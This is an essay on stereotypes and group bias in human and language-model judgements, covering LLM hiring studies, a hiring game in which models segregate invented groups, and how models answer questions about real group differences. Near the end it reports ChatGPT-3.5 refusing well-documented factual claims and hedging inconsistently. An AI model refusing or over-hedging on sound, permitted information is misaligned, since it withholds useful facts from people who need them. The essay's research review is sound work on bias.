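When people judge an individual, they rely much more on what they know about that individual than on the person's group. Jussim and colleagues report that clear information about the individual has an average effect of *r* = .70 on people's judgements, while stereotypes have an average effect of no more than about .10. Without individual information, the effect of stereotypes rises to .25. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in judgements that each explains: about half for individual information, 1 percent for stereotypes, and 6 percent for stereotypes when people know nothing else.

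This pattern fits Bayes' rule, but it doesn't show that people give stereotypes the right weight, because that depends on how much the groups really differ. Relying on a stereotype also makes judgments more accurate for some people and less accurate for others. In one study that Jussim and colleagues cite, conservatives applied stereotypes of gay men more readily than liberals did. The conservatives were more accurate about men who fitted the stereotypes, while the liberals were more accurate about men who did not.

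Language models also seem to rely on group membership more when they have less information. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. The models favoured female and Black candidates and penalized disabled ones. They rewarded marginalized candidates more for the same qualifications, but penalized them more when the application gave no signs of productivity.

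Other studies also find that models prefer women, but the results for race are less consistent. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), models were more likely to hire women than men, although people showed no such preference. Llama and Mistral models favoured African Americans over White people, while Qwen models slightly favoured White people. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models considered women more qualified than otherwise identical men and were up to three times as likely to hire them. However, the models recommended lower pay for women, in some models about 89 cents for every dollar paid to a man.

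These results provide little evidence about whether the models' beliefs are accurate. A model that favours women may overestimate their average ability, or it may estimate it accurately and favour them anyway.

### Sorting groups that do not differ

A model can also develop a group belief during a task. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. The player fills 40 vacancies in an imaginary city. For each vacancy, the player chooses among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player learns at once whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if it did. The player does not know that every applicant has a 90 percent chance of success in every job.

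The jobs fall into four types, according to whether people see the workers as competent and as warm. For example, people see doctors as both and janitors as neither. To measure segregation, the researchers calculated the entropy of each group's hires across the four types, subtracted it from the maximum of 2, and averaged the results. The score is 0 if every group is spread evenly across the types, 1 if each group is split evenly between two types, and 2 if each group does only one type.

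| Who did the hiring | Segregation score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with written reasoning | 0.89 |
| Leading models, on average | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without written reasoning | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Within each family, newer and larger models segregated more. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may score differently. The score also counts every group equally, however few of its members get jobs. If one group got 37 jobs spread evenly over the four types and the other three got one each, the score would be about 1.5. A model can therefore score high because it hardly hired some groups.

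The segregation mostly comes from generalizing from too few cases. Suppose a player who knows nothing about the groups hires a Tufa doctor, who succeeds. A standard estimate of the Tufas' success rate is then two thirds, while the estimate for the other groups is still one half. The player therefore picks another Tufa, who will probably succeed as well. After ten successes in a row, the estimate for the Tufas is 11/12, close to the true 90 percent, but the estimate for the other groups is still one half because the player has never tried them.

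Each choice is sensible and loses no points in this game. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021) describe the general problem in the title of their paper on people, *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*. After playing the hiring game, people rated some groups as more competent or caring than others. The measures for models cover only their choices, so it would be useful to also ask a model afterwards what percentage of Wekis would succeed as doctors.

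The groups are invented, so the models could hardly have learned beliefs about them in training. Wu and colleagues also checked this by having five models fill single vacancies without any earlier results, 20 times for each of 20 jobs. The pooled choices scored between 0.03 and 0.23, which they considered reassuring because random choice scores 0.25 in the full game. But the full game has 40 choices, and over 400 choices random choice would score only about 0.02, so some models did start with slight leanings.

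Claude Sonnet 4 without written reasoning had the highest of these scores and also sorted the groups most consistently from one game to the next. A slight bias may have decided its first hires, and their success would then have reinforced the pattern. Most models' assignments varied between games about as much as people's did, as we would expect if early luck determined them.

Wu and colleagues also tried to reduce segregation. Raising the temperature or having models write out their reasoning helped little. The most effective change was a bonus for variety, which shrank each time the model hired from the same group for the same type of job. With this bonus, nearly all the models segregated less than random choice would. But when the researchers made each group truly better at one type of job, the bonus reduced the number of successful hires.

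In a similar game about resettling refugees, most models segregated ethnic groups less when they knew each person's age and education. They may have used this individual evidence in place of the group label, but because age and education were assigned at random, they may just have sorted people by education instead.

A model could therefore pass a test of stated beliefs, which starts a new conversation for each question, and still develop a false belief during use. To detect such beliefs, a researcher has to test the model again after it has made a long series of decisions.

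### Associations that predict choices

Bai and colleagues tested whether the word associations of apparently unbiased models carry over into the models' decisions. They had models write short profiles of two people and then assign each person to one of two roles. GPT-4 tended to recommend a Black candidate for a secretary's job and a White candidate for an executive's. For a married couple called Julia and Ben, it tended to choose Julia to lead a workshop on weddings and Ben to lead one on management. Across eight models, the choices were biased on 19 of 21 stereotypes, usually against the marginalized group, although the models favoured gay candidates.

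For GPT-4, the researchers put the association test and the decision in the same prompt. The association score runs from −1 to 1, and each additional point multiplied the odds that the model would choose against the marginalized group by 2.68. If those odds were even at a score of 0, the model would choose against the group about 73 percent of the time at a score of 1.

This may overstate how well associations predict decisions. A model that has just paired "Julia" with "wedding" may repeat the pairing to stay consistent, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their decision task closely resembles the association test. GPT-4 also showed less bias when it answered yes or no about one person at a time than when it chose between two people. A forced choice can turn a slight preference into a consistent one, as with the employer who always picks the applicant from P.

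Bias tests that resemble the decision less closely may not predict it at all. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models on a standard test of whether they link occupations with men or women, and on three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary customers, and exercises for English learners. Using the standard test to choose the least biased model for these tasks worked no better than chance. Results on one realistic task didn't predict results on the others either.

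Researchers should therefore test a model's decisions separately from its stated beliefs, in conditions as close as possible to the intended use. They can first ask the model what percentage of each group could do a job. They can then show it sets of applications that are identical except for the applicant's group, with weak evidence of ability in some sets and strong evidence in others, and ask for each applicant's chance of success. Bayes' rule gives the estimates that would follow from the model's own percentages. If the percentages are wrong, the model's belief about the groups is inaccurate. If they are right but group membership changes the estimates more than Bayes' rule implies, the model is misusing an accurate belief. Finally, researchers can have the model choose between applicants to see whether its choices follow its estimates.

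### What a model should say about a real difference

When a user asks about a real group difference, a model can state the figure, hedge or decline. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue for acknowledging such differences. They found that 32 of 37 fairness benchmarks rewarded models for treating groups alike, even though groups sometimes differ in ways that matter. In one of their examples, Claude wrongly answered that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women. Prompting a model to remove bias from its answers can make such errors worse.

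Wang and colleagues separate questions of fact from questions of value. For example, whether Black Americans are underrepresented among university teachers is a question of fact, but whether anyone should try to change this depends on one's values. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on value questions. Models gave the benchmark's preferred answer more often when they first had to decide whether the difference between the groups was relevant. But people can reasonably reject some of those preferred answers. The study also left out factual questions, so it doesn't show that this method makes a model's figures more accurate.

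For factual questions with good data, the best answer usually gives the figure and its spread. A user who learns only that group E averages 1.2 points more than group A may think the two groups barely overlap. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a random member of A still scores higher than a random member of E about one time in five. Giving the figure's date and source also helps the user check it.

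Generic claims such as "immigrants work low-wage jobs" leave all of this out. *The social and cultural and syntactic and semantic life of generics* (2021) argues that such sentences present a group's properties as enduring and inherent. A listener may conclude that nearly all immigrants have low-wage jobs and always will. Zhu (2026) would still let chatbots make generic claims about groups, as long as they explain how widely the claim applies and whether the pattern could change. Generics are a normal way to teach and explain, and may be easier to follow than a list of percentages.

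Hedging makes sense when the surveys are small, old or contradictory, or when the model's estimate changes with the wording. A good hedge still contains information, such as "between 50 and 65 percent in surveys from the 2010s". Zhu found that ChatGPT-3.5, a model from 2022, hedged inconsistently and sometimes refused well-documented claims, including that women are more likely to be attacked while walking alone at night. Vague or selective caution can keep useful facts from people who need them.

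The argument for declining to give a figure is that users can quote it without its caveats or use it against someone. Declining is most reasonable when no sound figure exists, as with claims about which nationality is laziest. When a sound figure does exist, a refusal leaves users with their own beliefs, which may be less accurate, and doesn't stop the model from relying on group associations in its decisions. If an employer asks for group averages to choose between two applicants, the model can decline to rank the applicants by group and explain that their test results are better evidence. It can also warn that the law may forbid using the averages.
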